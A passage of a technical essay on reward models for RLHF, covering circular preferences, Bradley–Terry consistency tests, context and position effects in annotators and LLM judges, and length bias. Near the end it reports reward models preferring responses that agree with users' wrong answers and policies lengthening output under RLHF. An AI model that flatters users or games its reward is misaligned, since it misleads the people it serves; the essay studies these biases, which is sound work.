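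Tversky expected people to compare by attribute when they see the attributes side by side, and to evaluate each option as a whole when they see the options one at a time. Annotators usually see both responses together, so they may well compare by attribute. A scalar reward model has to reproduce those comparisons by scoring each response alone.

### Consistent people and circular majorities

A group can have circular preferences even if none of its members does. Suppose three raters rank three responses as follows.

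| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | Z |
| 2 | Y | Z | X |
| 3 | Z | X | Y |

Of three raters, two prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. No set of scores can match this cycle of majority preferences, because X would have to score higher than Y, Y higher than Z, and Z higher than X. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if there are no ties, some set of scores matches the majority on every pair exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle.

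They also argue that circles are almost inevitable. If each rater's ranking is an independent draw from Luce's model of choice, and no response is much stronger or weaker than the rest, the probability of at least one circle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. But this result assumes a fixed number of raters, and a single circle among thousands of responses is enough to satisfy it. The circles come from the small size of the panel. Under Luce's model, the share of an unlimited population that prefers one response to another follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, so responses of different strengths would form no circles. Lasting disagreement between groups, as in the table, is a better reason to expect circles.

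Tversky's theorem also applies to groups if each group is treated as an attribute. Suppose each group follows its own Bradley–Terry model. A group's support for a response can't exceed 100%, so it levels off as the group's score gap grows, and the group's contribution to the overall vote is a curved function of that gap. With three or more such groups, some possible set of responses will therefore produce a circular majority.

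Pooled percentages may not be enough to tell what caused a circle. Three majorities of two thirds could come from three groups with different rankings, from people who change their minds like the professor, or from identical people who all lean the same way around the circle. Comparing more responses helps if the groups are simple enough. *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves the result mentioned earlier, that the exact percentages for five or more items are nearly always enough to recover two Bradley–Terry groups. Five items give ten percentages for nine unknowns, which are four score gaps for each group and one group's share of the population. Four items give only six percentages for seven unknowns. Even with five or more items, the percentages aren't enough to tell which annotator belongs to which group, and the proof doesn't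 cover a third group.

### The cycle test

Preferences can fail to fit a reward model even when there is no circular majority, because the Bradley–Terry model also requires the sizes of the preferences to be consistent with one another. Let $\ell_{AB}$ be the log odds of choosing A over B, so that $\ell_{BA}=-\ell_{AB}$. Xing gives an exact test: when comparisons link all the responses and no choice is certain, Bradley–Terry scores exist if and only if the log odds add up to zero around every loop.

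It is easy to see that scores imply zero sums. Around the loop from A to B to C and back to A, the sum is

$$(r_A-r_B)+(r_B-r_C)+(r_C-r_A)=0,$$

because every score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

Conversely, if every loop adds up to zero, we can construct the scores. We pick any response as a reference and give it a score of 0. To score another response, we follow a chain of comparisons from it to the reference and add up the log odds along the way. Every chain gives the same total, because going out along one and back along another makes a loop, which adds up to zero. If people have compared responses A and B, one chain from A goes to B and then follows B's chain to the reference, so $r_A=\ell_{AB}+r_B$. The score gap therefore equals the log odds, as the Bradley–Terry model requires.

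Suppose 77% choose A over B, 77% choose B over C and 77% choose A over C. These choices satisfy both weak and strong transitivity, but the log odds around the loop sum to 1.2 + 1.2 − 1.2 = 1.2 rather than zero, so no Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce all three percentages.

### A response that wins every comparison and ranks second

Training produces scores whether or not the choices pass this test. Xing uses three responses, with true values of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, to show how misleading the scores can be. Most annotators choose the better response in every pair, but they pay more attention to some pairs than to others, so the log odds are 1 for A over B, 1 for A over C and 5 for B over C, in some small unit.

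When the log odds are small and all three pairs are equally common, fitting the Bradley–Terry model is nearly the same as minimising the squared errors. With C's score fixed at 0, the fit minimises

$$(r_A-r_B-1)^2+(r_A-1)^2+(r_B-5)^2 .$$

Setting the derivatives to zero gives $2r_A-r_B=2$ and $2r_B-r_A=4$, so $r_A=8/3$ and $r_B=10/3$. B ranks above A, although A wins both of its comparisons. The log odds around the loop add up to 1 + 5 − 1 = 5 instead of 0. The fit spreads this error equally, shifting each pair by 5/3, which is enough to reverse the narrow preference for A over B.

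The reversal also happens when the log odds are larger. With a unit of 0.4, 60% choose A over B, 60% choose A over C and 88% choose B over C, but the fitted model gives A only a 47% chance of being chosen over B.

The ranking also depends on how often the developer samples each pair. In the small-unit case, A would rank first if annotators compared A with B more than twice as often as they compared any other pair. Two developers could therefore train on the same people's preferences and get opposite rankings because they sampled the pairs at different rates.

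### Circular patterns in Chatbot Arena votes

Xing looked for such loops in votes from Chatbot Arena, with chatbots as the items instead of single responses. Excluding ties and pairs with fewer than 100 votes left 32 chatbots, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. Xing measured the cyclic share, the proportion of the squared log odds, weighted by the number of votes, that no set of scores can reproduce. In the example with log odds of 1, 1 and 5, the cyclic share is 31%.

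The cyclic share of the votes was 4.2%. Random variation alone would make this share greater than zero, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from a fitted Bradley–Terry model. The simulated share averaged 2.5%, and the chance of it reaching 4.2% was p = 0.008. The result remained significant when the minimum number of votes per pair was 50 (p = 0.046) or 200 (p = 0.008). When ties counted as half a win for each side, it weakened to p = 0.06.

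The votes come from many people and cover many kinds of prompt, and differences across either could produce a circular pattern, as with the three raters. Arena also chose which chatbots to pair. The test is therefore good evidence that no single set of scores fits these pooled votes exactly, but not evidence that any voter has circular preferences or that uneven attention is the cause.

The misfit is also small. After correcting for random variation, Xing estimates that the best scores lose about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, roughly the loss from predicting 50% when the true figure is 52%.

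### Circles in language-model judges

A pairwise judge's preferences can be circular because it doesn't have to score each response separately. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two OpenAI models compare chatbots' responses to the AlpacaEval instructions. Across four sets of three chatbots, the judge's preferences were not transitive on 4 to 8% of instructions for GPT-4-Turbo and 21 to 23% for the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. Random choices would be circular 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible outcomes for three pairs are circular.

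GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were most often circular when the three chatbots were similar in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate hardly varied, perhaps because it could barely tell the responses apart. Some of the circularity came from sensitivity to the order of the responses. Both judges are several generations old, so these results are better evidence of how a judge's strength affects circularity than of how often current judges' preferences are circular.

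When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions and both orders, they found no circles among 20 chatbots. The sizes of the wins were still inconsistent, so ranking the chatbots by their results against one opponent gave different orders for different opponents. Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to comparisons of every pair produced a ranking closer to the human one, with a rank correlation of 96.4% instead of 95.0%. A single scale therefore summarized the preferences usefully, even though they did not fit it perfectly.

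*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure, 68% non-transitivity for the judge Qwen2.5-Max. This is the share of responses in a circular cluster, not the share of circular triples, and a tie links two responses in both directions. If X beats Y and both tie with Z, all three count as part of a cluster. When each question has many responses, a few ties can put most of them in one cluster.

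Yu and colleagues also removed the judgements that caused these clusters, about a fifth of the total, and trained a smaller judge on the rest. Its rate was 50.5%, compared with 64.3% for the same judge trained on all the judgements, but its agreement with people rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A judge can be consistent without being accurate. For example, one that always picked the longer response would never make circular judgements.

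### Models without a single scale

A general preference model drops the scores. It takes both responses and estimates the probability that one beats the other, with no requirement that the log odds add up to zero around a loop. Without scores to maximise, training needs a different goal. Nash learning from human feedback, which Liu and colleagues credit to Google DeepMind, treats training as a game between two language models, each trying to write responses that beat the other's. The aim is the model π that does best against its toughest opponent π′:

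$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\ P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

For the three raters' preferences, the solution is to write X, Y and Z a third of the time each, which wins half the time against any opponent. In Xing's example the solution is always to write A, because A beats both alternatives, whereas maximising the fitted scores would always produce B. (Both methods normally add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which these solutions ignore.)

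Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, the solution is a single response exactly when one response beats every other. They present mixed solutions as a way to preserve minority preferences. That protection is limited, because the model would still write only one response if that response beat each rival with just 51% of the votes.

Defenders of scalar reward models can reply that the misfit is too small to matter. The Arena votes lose very little information when placed on a single scale, and GPT-4-Turbo's circular preferences were most common among responses close in quality, where a wrong choice matters least. Judging both responses together also isn't always more accurate. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that GPT-4o was right on RewardBench 90.5% of the time when it ranked pairs and 88.0% when it scored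 responses singly. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B did better with single scores, at 79.3% compared with 74.2%.

Perhaps a reward model shouldn't reproduce circular preferences anyway. Someone who would pay a little to swap X for Z, Z for Y and Y for X would end up where they started with less money, and Tversky cites evidence that people tend to correct their circular choices when they see them. But this argument doesn't apply to circular majorities, in which nobody has made a mistake. A single scale could also fit the Arena votes much worse on particular prompts than it does on average. The pooled votes can't rule that out, and preference datasets with only two responses per prompt contain no circular preferences to test.

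### What an explanation of the scores leaves out

In the version of Xing's example with percentages, the fitted model scores B 0.12 above A. A method that divides this gap among attributes could describe the model exactly, but it would still be wrong about what people prefer, because 60% of them choose A over B. The gap exists only because B did so much better than A against C, a response the explanation wouldn't mention.

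An explanation of a scalar model's preference between responses A and B consists of facts about each response, so it has to leave out anything that holds only for the pair. For example, it can't include a large difference in accuracy that matters more than in proportion to its size. It also leaves out disagreement between groups, because a single score gap replaces the groups' separate gaps. Checking the explanation against the reward model can't reveal these omissions, because the scores lack the same information. Finding them requires choices that form loops, such as those between all three pairs of three responses to the same prompt.

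To find out whether individual annotators have circular preferences, researchers would need each person to judge all three pairs many times. The rates at which a person makes the three circular choices would have to add up to more than 2, the most that changing preferences allow. If someone made each circular choice 75% of the time, the total would be 2.25, and a test would need about 60 repetitions of each pair for an 80% chance of detecting the circle. With 20 repetitions, as in the gambling experiments, the person would have to make the circular choices about 81% of the time on average for the same chance of detection.

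Regenwetter and colleagues recommend letting people say that they have no preference, since forcing them to choose can create artificial circular preferences. They also placed unrelated pairs between repetitions of the same pair to limit the effect of memory. Memory is harder to limit with responses, because people remember a text better than a gamble. Researchers could instead write many sets of three responses that differ in the same ways, for instance with the most accurate response always the least clear. The limit of 2 would still apply to one person's choices across all the sets, even if their ranking changed from one set to the next.

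## Whether a preference depends on the alternative and the setting

A reward model trained on the running example learns that 77% of people choose A over B. The figure might have been different if the annotators had also seen a third response, read B first, or judged each response alone. Psychologists call it a context effect when the preference between the same two options changes with the other alternatives, the order or the setting. A scalar reward model gives A one score for a given prompt, so it can't represent most of these shifts, even though they affect the choices it learns from.

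### Luce's condition and Debreu's objection

Luce's rule for choosing option $i$ from a set $S$ uses the strength $v$ of each option:

$$P(i\mid S)=\frac{v_i}{\sum_{j\in S}v_j}.$$

With only two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model. In a larger set, the odds of choosing A over B are still $v_A/v_B$, whatever the other options are. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives.

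The economist Gérard Debreu objected in 1960 that Luce's rule fails when some options are near-duplicates. *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) gives a numerical version of his objection. A traveller choosing between one bus and a train takes the bus 60% of the time. If there are three buses that differ only in colour, which the traveller ignores, the traveller might take each bus 20% of the time and the train 40%. Under Luce's rule, the strengths would be 1.5 for each bus and 1 for the train, so the train's share would fall to 1/5.5, or 18%.

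A new option takes its share mainly from the options it resembles, a general pattern Tversky called the similarity effect. In experiments published in 1972, people chose among three gambles or three college applicants, two of which were nearly alike. They chose the third more often than Luce's rule predicted.

In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto had students choose between products such as beers or restaurants, with and without a decoy that was clearly worse than one of the two products but not the other. *Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation* describes how adding the decoy can shift choices towards the product that beats it, which is called the attraction effect. *Attraction to similar options* illustrates this with cinema popcorn, where a small tub costs \$3 and a large one \$6.50. Hardly anyone should want a medium tub at \$7, since it is smaller and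 more expensive than the large one, but adding it makes the large tub more popular.

The compromise effect, which Itamar Simonson reported in 1989, favours the middle option. *Deviations of rational choice* recounts a demonstration by Tversky and Simonson. People offered a cheap, basic camera and a mid-range one chose each about equally often. When another group could also choose an expensive camera, about half took the mid-range one and a quarter took each of the others. Adding the expensive camera therefore raised the odds of choosing the mid-range one over the basic one from about even to about 2 to 1. *Multialternative Decision by Sampling* points out that the existence of these effects rules out every theory in which each option has one value and those values alone determine the choice. The size of the effects is less certain, since *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects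 in multiattribute decision-making* (Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp, 2022) finds pitfalls in a measure that many of the experiments used.

All three effects need at least three options, but most annotators see only two responses. Rankings of several responses, such as those used for InstructGPT, are an exception. In such a ranking, a slightly worse version of A may help A beat B, and the training data would record A's win without showing that the decoy was present.

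### Similar responses are easier to compare

Even when there are only two options, the similarity between them affects the choice. In 1969 Tversky and Edward Russo showed prison inmates in Michigan many pairs of rectangles and asked which was larger. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) describes three of the rectangles. The first was slightly larger than the other two, which had equal areas. The inmates chose the first 85% of the time over the one with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time over the one with a different shape. When shown the two rectangles of equal area, they chose each equally often.

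No set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce these figures, because the model requires rectangles that tie with each other to do equally well against a third. If all three pairs are equally common, the best fit gives the similar-shaped rectangle a lower score than the different-shaped one, and predicts that people would call the different-shaped one larger 57% of the time. Without direct comparisons between those two, the prediction would be 74%. The similar-shaped rectangle scores lower only because people could see more easily that it was smaller than the first.

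He and Natenzon study a formula that allows for this:

$$P(A\succ B)=F\!\left(\frac{u(A)-u(B)}{d(A,B)}\right).$$

Here $u$ is the value of an option, $d$ measures how different the two options are, and $F$ is an increasing function such as σ. The same difference in value makes the choice more lopsided when the options are alike. Thurstone's original law has this form, because impressions of similar items tend to be correlated and the correlation makes $d$ smaller. His simplified Case V and the Bradley–Terry model both make $d$ constant. Junnan He and Paulo Natenzon prove that the formula fits a set of choice probabilities exactly when they satisfy moderate transitivity. This means that if people usually prefer A to B and B to C, the probability of choosing A over C exceeds the smaller of the other two probabilities, unless all three are equal.

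The question about the rectangles had a correct answer, but the same pattern appears in matters of taste. In an experiment with 21 students at Caltech, the researchers adjusted two lotteries, A and B, until each student chose them equally often. A third lottery, C, was better than A in every respect. The students chose C over A 95% of the time, but chose C over B only 78% of the time.

This matters for explanations based on edits, which compare a response with a nearly identical rewrite. People can easily see the one thing that changed. For example, a large majority may reject jargon in these pairs even if jargon would decide few choices between separately written responses.

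### Differences that only a comparison reveals

Some attributes are hard to judge without an alternative. In 1996 the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked students what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw only one, which Hsee called separate evaluation, offered an average of \$24 for the intact dictionary and \$20 for the torn one. Students who saw both, which he called joint evaluation, offered \$19 for the intact dictionary and \$27 for the torn one. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see a dictionary with 20,000, but a torn cover is easy to judge on its own.

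Annotators who produce preference data evaluate responses jointly, so they may notice that response B omits a drug's side effect only because response A mentions it. Users of the language model usually get one response and evaluate it separately. A reward model trained on pairs therefore learns to reward differences that many users would never notice. This is useful if the difference is a missing side effect, but wasteful if it is a slightly warmer opening.

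### Order and earlier choices

The order of the responses can shift the odds without changing either text. Suppose A leads B by 1.2 in log odds, and whichever response comes first gets a bonus of 0.5. If a developer randomises the order, A beats B 85% of the time when it comes first and 67% when it comes second, or about 76% overall, so the learned gap falls only to 1.14. But if A always comes first, the learned gap rises to 1.7. A developer who always lists the newer language model's response first would train a reward model to attribute this bonus to the newer model's style.

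Earlier choices can also matter. In 1992 Simonson and Tversky reported that people were less willing to pay extra for a longer tyre warranty if an earlier choice had offered one for less. An annotator who has just read several excellent answers could similarly expect more of the qualities that made them excellent. Shuffling the pairs spreads this effect over the whole dataset but doesn't remove it.

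Language models acting as pairwise judges also often favour the response in a particular position. Xu and colleagues found that having a strong judge compare each pair in both orders, then averaging the results, reduced this bias more than picking one order at random. With random orders and one judgement per pair, they also saw a few circular preferences among whole chatbots (for example, A over B, B over C, and C over A) that did not appear in the averaged results.

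A scalar reward model can have a position bias even though it reads one response at a time, because a prompt or a response can itself contain a list of options. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models and found position bias in both multiple-choice questions and free-form text. They reduced it by taking the difference between the model's average internal states for two groups of contrasting examples and removing that direction from its internal states. So the order of the options had affected the scores themselves, and an explanation of the model's scoring should mention it.

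### How the mix of pairs changes a weight

The effect of similarity shows how context effects in annotators' choices become properties of a scalar reward model. Suppose headings always add 1.2 to a response's value, and $d$ is 1 when the two responses are otherwise near-copies and 6 when they are quite different. Annotators then choose the response with headings 77% of the time when the responses are near-copies and 55% of the time when they are quite different (since 1.2/6 = 0.2).

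Suppose the reward model has a single weight, for headings, and every pair contains one response with headings and one without. Training then sets the weight so that the predicted share of pairs in which the response with headings is preferred equals the average share in the data.

| Near-copies among the pairs | Share choosing headings | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 66% | 0.66 |
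| 90% | 75% | 1.08 |

The annotators are the same in every row. A developer who samples both responses from one language model will probably collect many more near-copies than a developer who compares different companies' models, and the weights they fit could differ almost fourfold. At β = 0.1, the ideal trained language model would multiply the odds of using headings by about 18 in the first case and by about 49,000 in the last.

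Any sound explanation method would give 0.29 for the first reward model and 1.08 for the last, and both values would be faithful. It would be a mistake to conclude from the difference that the second developer's annotators care more about headings. Checking for this mistake requires the pairs, or at least a record of how similar they were.

### Decoys and language models

Researchers have recently run several tests of whether language models' choices depend on the alternatives in the way people's do. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, studied Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. In the main task, Jev sorted customers' messages by what the customers wanted. For each message, the researchers took the right label and the strongest wrong one, added a third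 option, and measured the change in the log odds between the first two.

Every kind of added option changed the odds, typically by 0.20 to 0.52, compared with 0.15 to 0.17 for random variation between identical runs. An option resembling the wrong label took probability from that label and moved the log odds 0.10 towards the right one. This is the similarity effect; the attraction effect would have moved them towards the wrong label. When the added option was a paraphrase of the wrong label, the right label's probability fell only from 65.6% to 64.0%, whereas under Luce's rule it would have fallen to about 49%. In Jev's choices, the paraphrase took probability mainly from the wrong label, much as a second bus takes riders mainly from the first in Debreu's example.

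For comparison, a model that scored each option separately hardly violated independence, with shifts of 0.01 to 0.03, while a language model that read all the options in its prompt had shifts of 0.70 to 1.10. When the researchers asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option, its answers almost stopped depending on the list, but it picked the right label 8.7 percentage points less often.

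*Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives an example from survey questions. A model asked how important family is might answer "very important" with 84% probability and "not very important" with 7%. Removing the option "not at all important", which had almost no probability, might change these to 75% and 15%, so the odds between them would drop from 12:1 to 5:1.

These models were choosing labels and survey answers, but *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested models that judge responses. Two Llama 3 models ranked responses A and B together with a third response, C, and then with D in place of C. The order of A and B reversed in 7.1% of cases for the larger model and 10.5% for the smaller one. When the third response came first in the list, the figures rose to 13.5% and 17.0%. The third response was taken from the dataset and not designed as a decoy, so the test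 can't show whether judges are subject to the attraction or the compromise effect. Some of the reversals would probably have happened with any small change to the prompt.

### Judging pairs and judging single responses

Tripathi and colleagues' main experiment is closer to Hsee's. They took pairs of chatbot responses from the benchmark MT-Bench, recorded which one each of four open-weight judges preferred, and had another language model rewrite the losing response to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering. The rewriter was told to keep the factual content unchanged, including any errors. When the judges compared the two responses directly, the rewritten loser became the winner about 35% of the time. When they scored each response alone from 1 to 7, this happened about 9% of the time.

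Scoring each response separately might resist distraction only because the scores are coarse. In a second dataset, where both responses followed all the formatting instructions, the judges gave them identical scores in 85 to 93% of cases, but declared a tie in only 2 to 7% of direct comparisons. To test whether the scores were too coarse to detect worse responses, Tripathi and colleagues made some responses break one, two or three of the instructions and made those responses more assertive. The separate scores still ranked the correct response first about as often as before, while the accuracy of direct comparisons fell sharply, especially when the response broke only one or two instructions. So the separate scores did reflect quality, at least for mistakes that a computer program can check.

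The 35% figure is harder to interpret because the MT-Bench questions are open-ended, and a clearer or more confident answer may be better. The study also didn't test a plain paraphrase, which would have shown how many preferences any rewrite would reverse. The results support scoring each response separately when there is a definite criterion and the judge must ignore style. They don't show that separate scores are better for choosing between two good essays, and GPT-4o was slightly more accurate on RewardBench when it compared pairs.

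### Preferences that depend on the prompt

A scalar reward model takes the prompt as input, so its preferences can depend on that part of the setting. Wang and colleagues tested seven formatting features on the Skywork reward model. On 512 prompts from a broad mixture of datasets, the model favoured only bold type. On 64 prompts asking how to do an everyday task, it also strongly favoured lists. A rule fitted to the broad mixture would include no preference for lists, and so would mispredict the model's preferences on the everyday-task prompts.

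Language models' own choices also depend on the situation. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) had models make pairwise choices in different deployment contexts. Choices between countries differed significantly in 37% of context pairs, and the rate at which models traded one outcome against another shifted by a median factor of 2.47. These changes were substantially larger than those from incidental rewording, so a general sensitivity to wording doesn't fully explain them.

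In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the description suggested buying for pleasure instead of for practical use. Context shifts people's choices in the same direction. Calling the purchase a special treat instead of a normal purchase raised the share of premium choices by 248%, and paying with a gift card instead of from a checking account raised it by 36%. A treat is arguably a good reason to buy the better product, but it is much less clear why a gift card would be.

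### Error or real dependence

On one view, context effects are errors in measuring a fixed value. If A is better than B, it is better whichever one the annotator reads first, and adding a decoy that nobody wants doesn't improve the response it resembles. On this view, developers should randomise the order, vary the alternatives, and choose the procedure that gives the most stable answers. A brief instruction can also help. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 chose the response with citation-like labels 85.8% of the time when both responses had the same content. In another test, it chose a worse response with such labels 50.5% of the time, and prompts that warned against being swayed by citations cut this to zero.

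The opposing view is that a response's value always depends on the situation. A numbered list suits a recipe but not a condolence letter, and a reward model that ignored the difference would be worse. The alternative can also legitimately affect the preference, as when A reveals what B left out. Removing every influence of the alternative would also remove that information, and Jev's lower accuracy with separate questions suggests that the loss can be substantial.

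Each view is right about some effects. Clearly, reading order shouldn't change a preference, but the kind of task is a relevant reason for one to change. The difference between joint and separate evaluation is harder to classify, and more preference data won't settle it because the dispute is about which preferences to count.

An experiment could settle many such cases by measuring how well people do when they use the responses. Researchers would collect pairs in which annotators prefer A when they see both responses, but other annotators, who see only one response each, rate B higher. They would then give A to one random group of users and B to another, have everyone carry out the task, and count the successes. Comparing the responses helped annotators notice something that matters if A's users do better, and distracted them if B's users do. Detecting a difference between success rates of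 70% and 80% would take about 290 people in each group, who could be spread over many pairs. The same design could test the preference for lists. If lists help people follow instructions but not with other questions, the reward model should favour them only for how-to prompts. The experiment wouldn't work for a condolence letter, which has no task to get right and whose value lies largely in how it affects the one person who reads it.

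## Response length as a test of competing explanations

Researchers disagree about whether reward models favour long responses because they are long. Some have found a strong preference for length, some hardly any, and some a preference for brevity. Yet length should be the easiest attribute to explain, because a program can measure it by counting words, whereas people might dispute which of two responses is clearer.

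### The finding that started the dispute

Language models tend to write longer responses after RLHF, and early studies mostly dismissed this as a side effect of the training algorithm. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, traced it to the reward models. They trained reward models on three datasets. WebGPT contains human choices between answers to general questions, Stack ranks answers to technical questions by upvotes, and RLCD pairs a helpful reply with a deliberately unhelpful one, both written by a language model. The researchers then sampled eight responses to each prompt and measured how length correlated with the reward model's score.

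| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between length and score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy of always picking the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Tokens per response before and after RLHF | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

WebGPT's annotators chose the longer answer only slightly more than half the time, yet the reward model's scores closely tracked length. For the last row, Singhal and colleagues grouped responses into 20-token length bands and measured how much the average score rose within each band during RLHF. On WebGPT, increases within bands made up only 2% of the total gain, and the rest came from responses moving into longer bands. The 2% is based on little data, because few responses from before and after training had similar lengths.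 With a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, lengths changed less and the within-band share was 15%.

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on length,

$$R=1-\left|\frac{\text{length}}{L}-1\right|,$$

which is highest when a response hits the target length $L$. Language models trained on this formula beat the starting model 56% of the time on WebGPT, compared with 58% for those trained on the real reward model. The results for the other two datasets were equally close. Language models stood in for the annotators who picked the winners, and they may favour length themselves. But length alone can't explain the result. Simply picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave longer WebGPT answers (141 tokens instead of 118), and these won only 48% of the time. Training for length must have changed something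 besides the number of words, and Singhal and colleagues suspect that the answers became more descriptive.

The correlations are open to the same suspicion, because longer answers usually contain more information. A reward model that rewarded information and ignored length could also produce a correlation of 0.72. More recent correlations are ambiguous in the same way. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports 0.53 for a standard Bradley–Terry reward model on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of right and wrong answers.

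### Lengthening a response and shortening it again

Reber and colleagues argue that length bias "may actually be mainly an artifact" of naive comparisons between long and short responses. They tested the reward models FsfairX, OffsetBias and ArmoRM with RATE, a method that compares two rewrites so that the rewriter's accidental changes cancel out. The texts were film reviews and answers from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Measured in standard deviations, the naive estimates of length's effect were much larger than RATE's.

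Eight sample answers from ELI5, with ArmoRM's scores for each version, show how this happens. Averaging them by each method gives the following estimates.

| Method | What it compares | Effect of length |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Long originals with short originals | 0.014 |
| Single rewrite | Originals with first rewrites | 0.019 |
| Double rewrite | First rewrites with second rewrites | 0.002 |

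When GPT-4o lengthened the four short answers, their scores rose by 0.029 on average. When it shortened them again, the scores fell by only 0.004. Most of the rise remained after the answers were short again, so something other than length must have caused it, probably tidier writing (one of the originals begins without a capital letter). Eight answers are too few to tell whether the remaining 0.002 is real. Judging by how much the effects vary, about 100 would be enough.

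OffsetBias was built to correct several suspected biases in FsfairX, including length bias. The double-rewrite estimates show a smaller improvement than the naive estimates do, and they indicate that OffsetBias may have started to penalise complexity.

Two things limit what these small effects show. First, GPT-4o was told to make each answer longer without changing anything else, which is impossible because the extra words also add content. RATE therefore measures the effect of whatever GPT-4o tends to add, which may be padding, detail or both. Second, the long and short originals may differ in length by more than an answer and its rewrite do, so some of the shrinkage in the estimates could come from a smaller change in length. Dividing each estimate by the difference in word count would make the comparison fairer.

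### Correct answers made wordier

Fein and colleagues report that length bias persists in all five reward models they tested. Four are recent and strong, including three from the Skywork family, and the fifth is an older model based on the DeBERTa network. For each question in a set of school mathematics questions, a language model wrote a correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer (184 words) and a wordier version of the correct answer (477 words). If wordiness has no effect, a reward model should prefer the wordier correct answer to the incorrect one as often as it prefers the original correct answer to the incorrect one.

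The DeBERTa model did no better than chance with the ordinary answers but usually picked the correct answer when it was wordy. Several of the newer models instead picked the incorrect answer more often when the correct one was wordy. Their developers had chosen training data to remove a preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. These models therefore have the opposite of the length bias that Singhal and colleagues described.

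The comparison uses a single rewrite, so the wordy versions may also contain new mistakes or awkward phrasing. Rewriting them a second time to make them short again would show how much these flaws affect the result.

To correct the bias, Fein and colleagues used the same technique as for position bias. Here the direction they removed, $\mathbf p$, is the difference between the average internal states for the wordy and the concise answers, scaled to length 1. Since the score is a weighted sum of the entries of the internal state $\mathbf h$, with weights $\mathbf w$, the effect on the score is easy to work out:

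$$\mathbf h'=\mathbf h-(\mathbf p^{\top}\mathbf h)\,\mathbf p,\qquad r'=r-(\mathbf p^{\top}\mathbf h)(\mathbf w^{\top}\mathbf p).$$

The subtracted term is the amount of wordiness in the internal state times the weight the model gives it. The correction therefore treats wordiness as one part of the score, much as ArmoRM treats verbosity. If a model penalises wordiness, the weight is negative and the correction raises the scores of wordy responses. The correction reduced the gaps in both directions, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The same technique reduced a bias against hedged answers.

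This method worked less well on two other biases. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models preferred responses that agreed with it on 24 to 63% of the questions they otherwise got right. Removing a direction for agreement also made them less likely to prefer responses that agreed with users who were right. The models also gave somewhat higher or lower scores to text typical of particular language models, with correlations of about 0.1 on average, and Fein and colleagues class this bias as too complex for a single direction. Length is therefore a comparatively simple case, which makes the disagreement about it more surprising.

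### Opposite signs in the same model

One of the Skywork models that Fein and colleagues describe as overcorrected shows a positive correlation of 0.27 between length and score on RewardBench 2. Both results can be true, because the longer responses in a benchmark may be better.

The correlation could also arise if prompts that call for long answers happen to have high zero points. Singhal and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing only responses to the same prompt.

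*Reward Bias Substitution* shows the problem with a published correction that estimates the trend of score against length and subtracts it. Across all prompts together, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Within single prompts, however, all four of the recent reward models then tended to score shorter responses higher, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. A developer who generates many responses to one prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one would therefore be selecting with a bias toward shorter responses.

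### What reward models learn about length from their data

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, asked how a preference for length gets into a reward model. They trained the same small model 25 times on different subsets of a preference dataset, so that each pair was in 20 of the training sets and missing from 5. A pair's memorisation score is

$$\text{CM}=\mathbb E[\,p(\text{chosen wins})\mid \text{pair in training}\,]-\mathbb E[\,p(\text{chosen wins})\mid \text{pair held out}\,].$$

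Suppose annotators chose a one-line answer over a long one. If models trained on this pair give the short answer a 90% chance of winning and models trained without it give 30%, the score is the difference, 0.6. The models trained on the pair learned this choice as an exception, since they would not have predicted it from the rest of the data.

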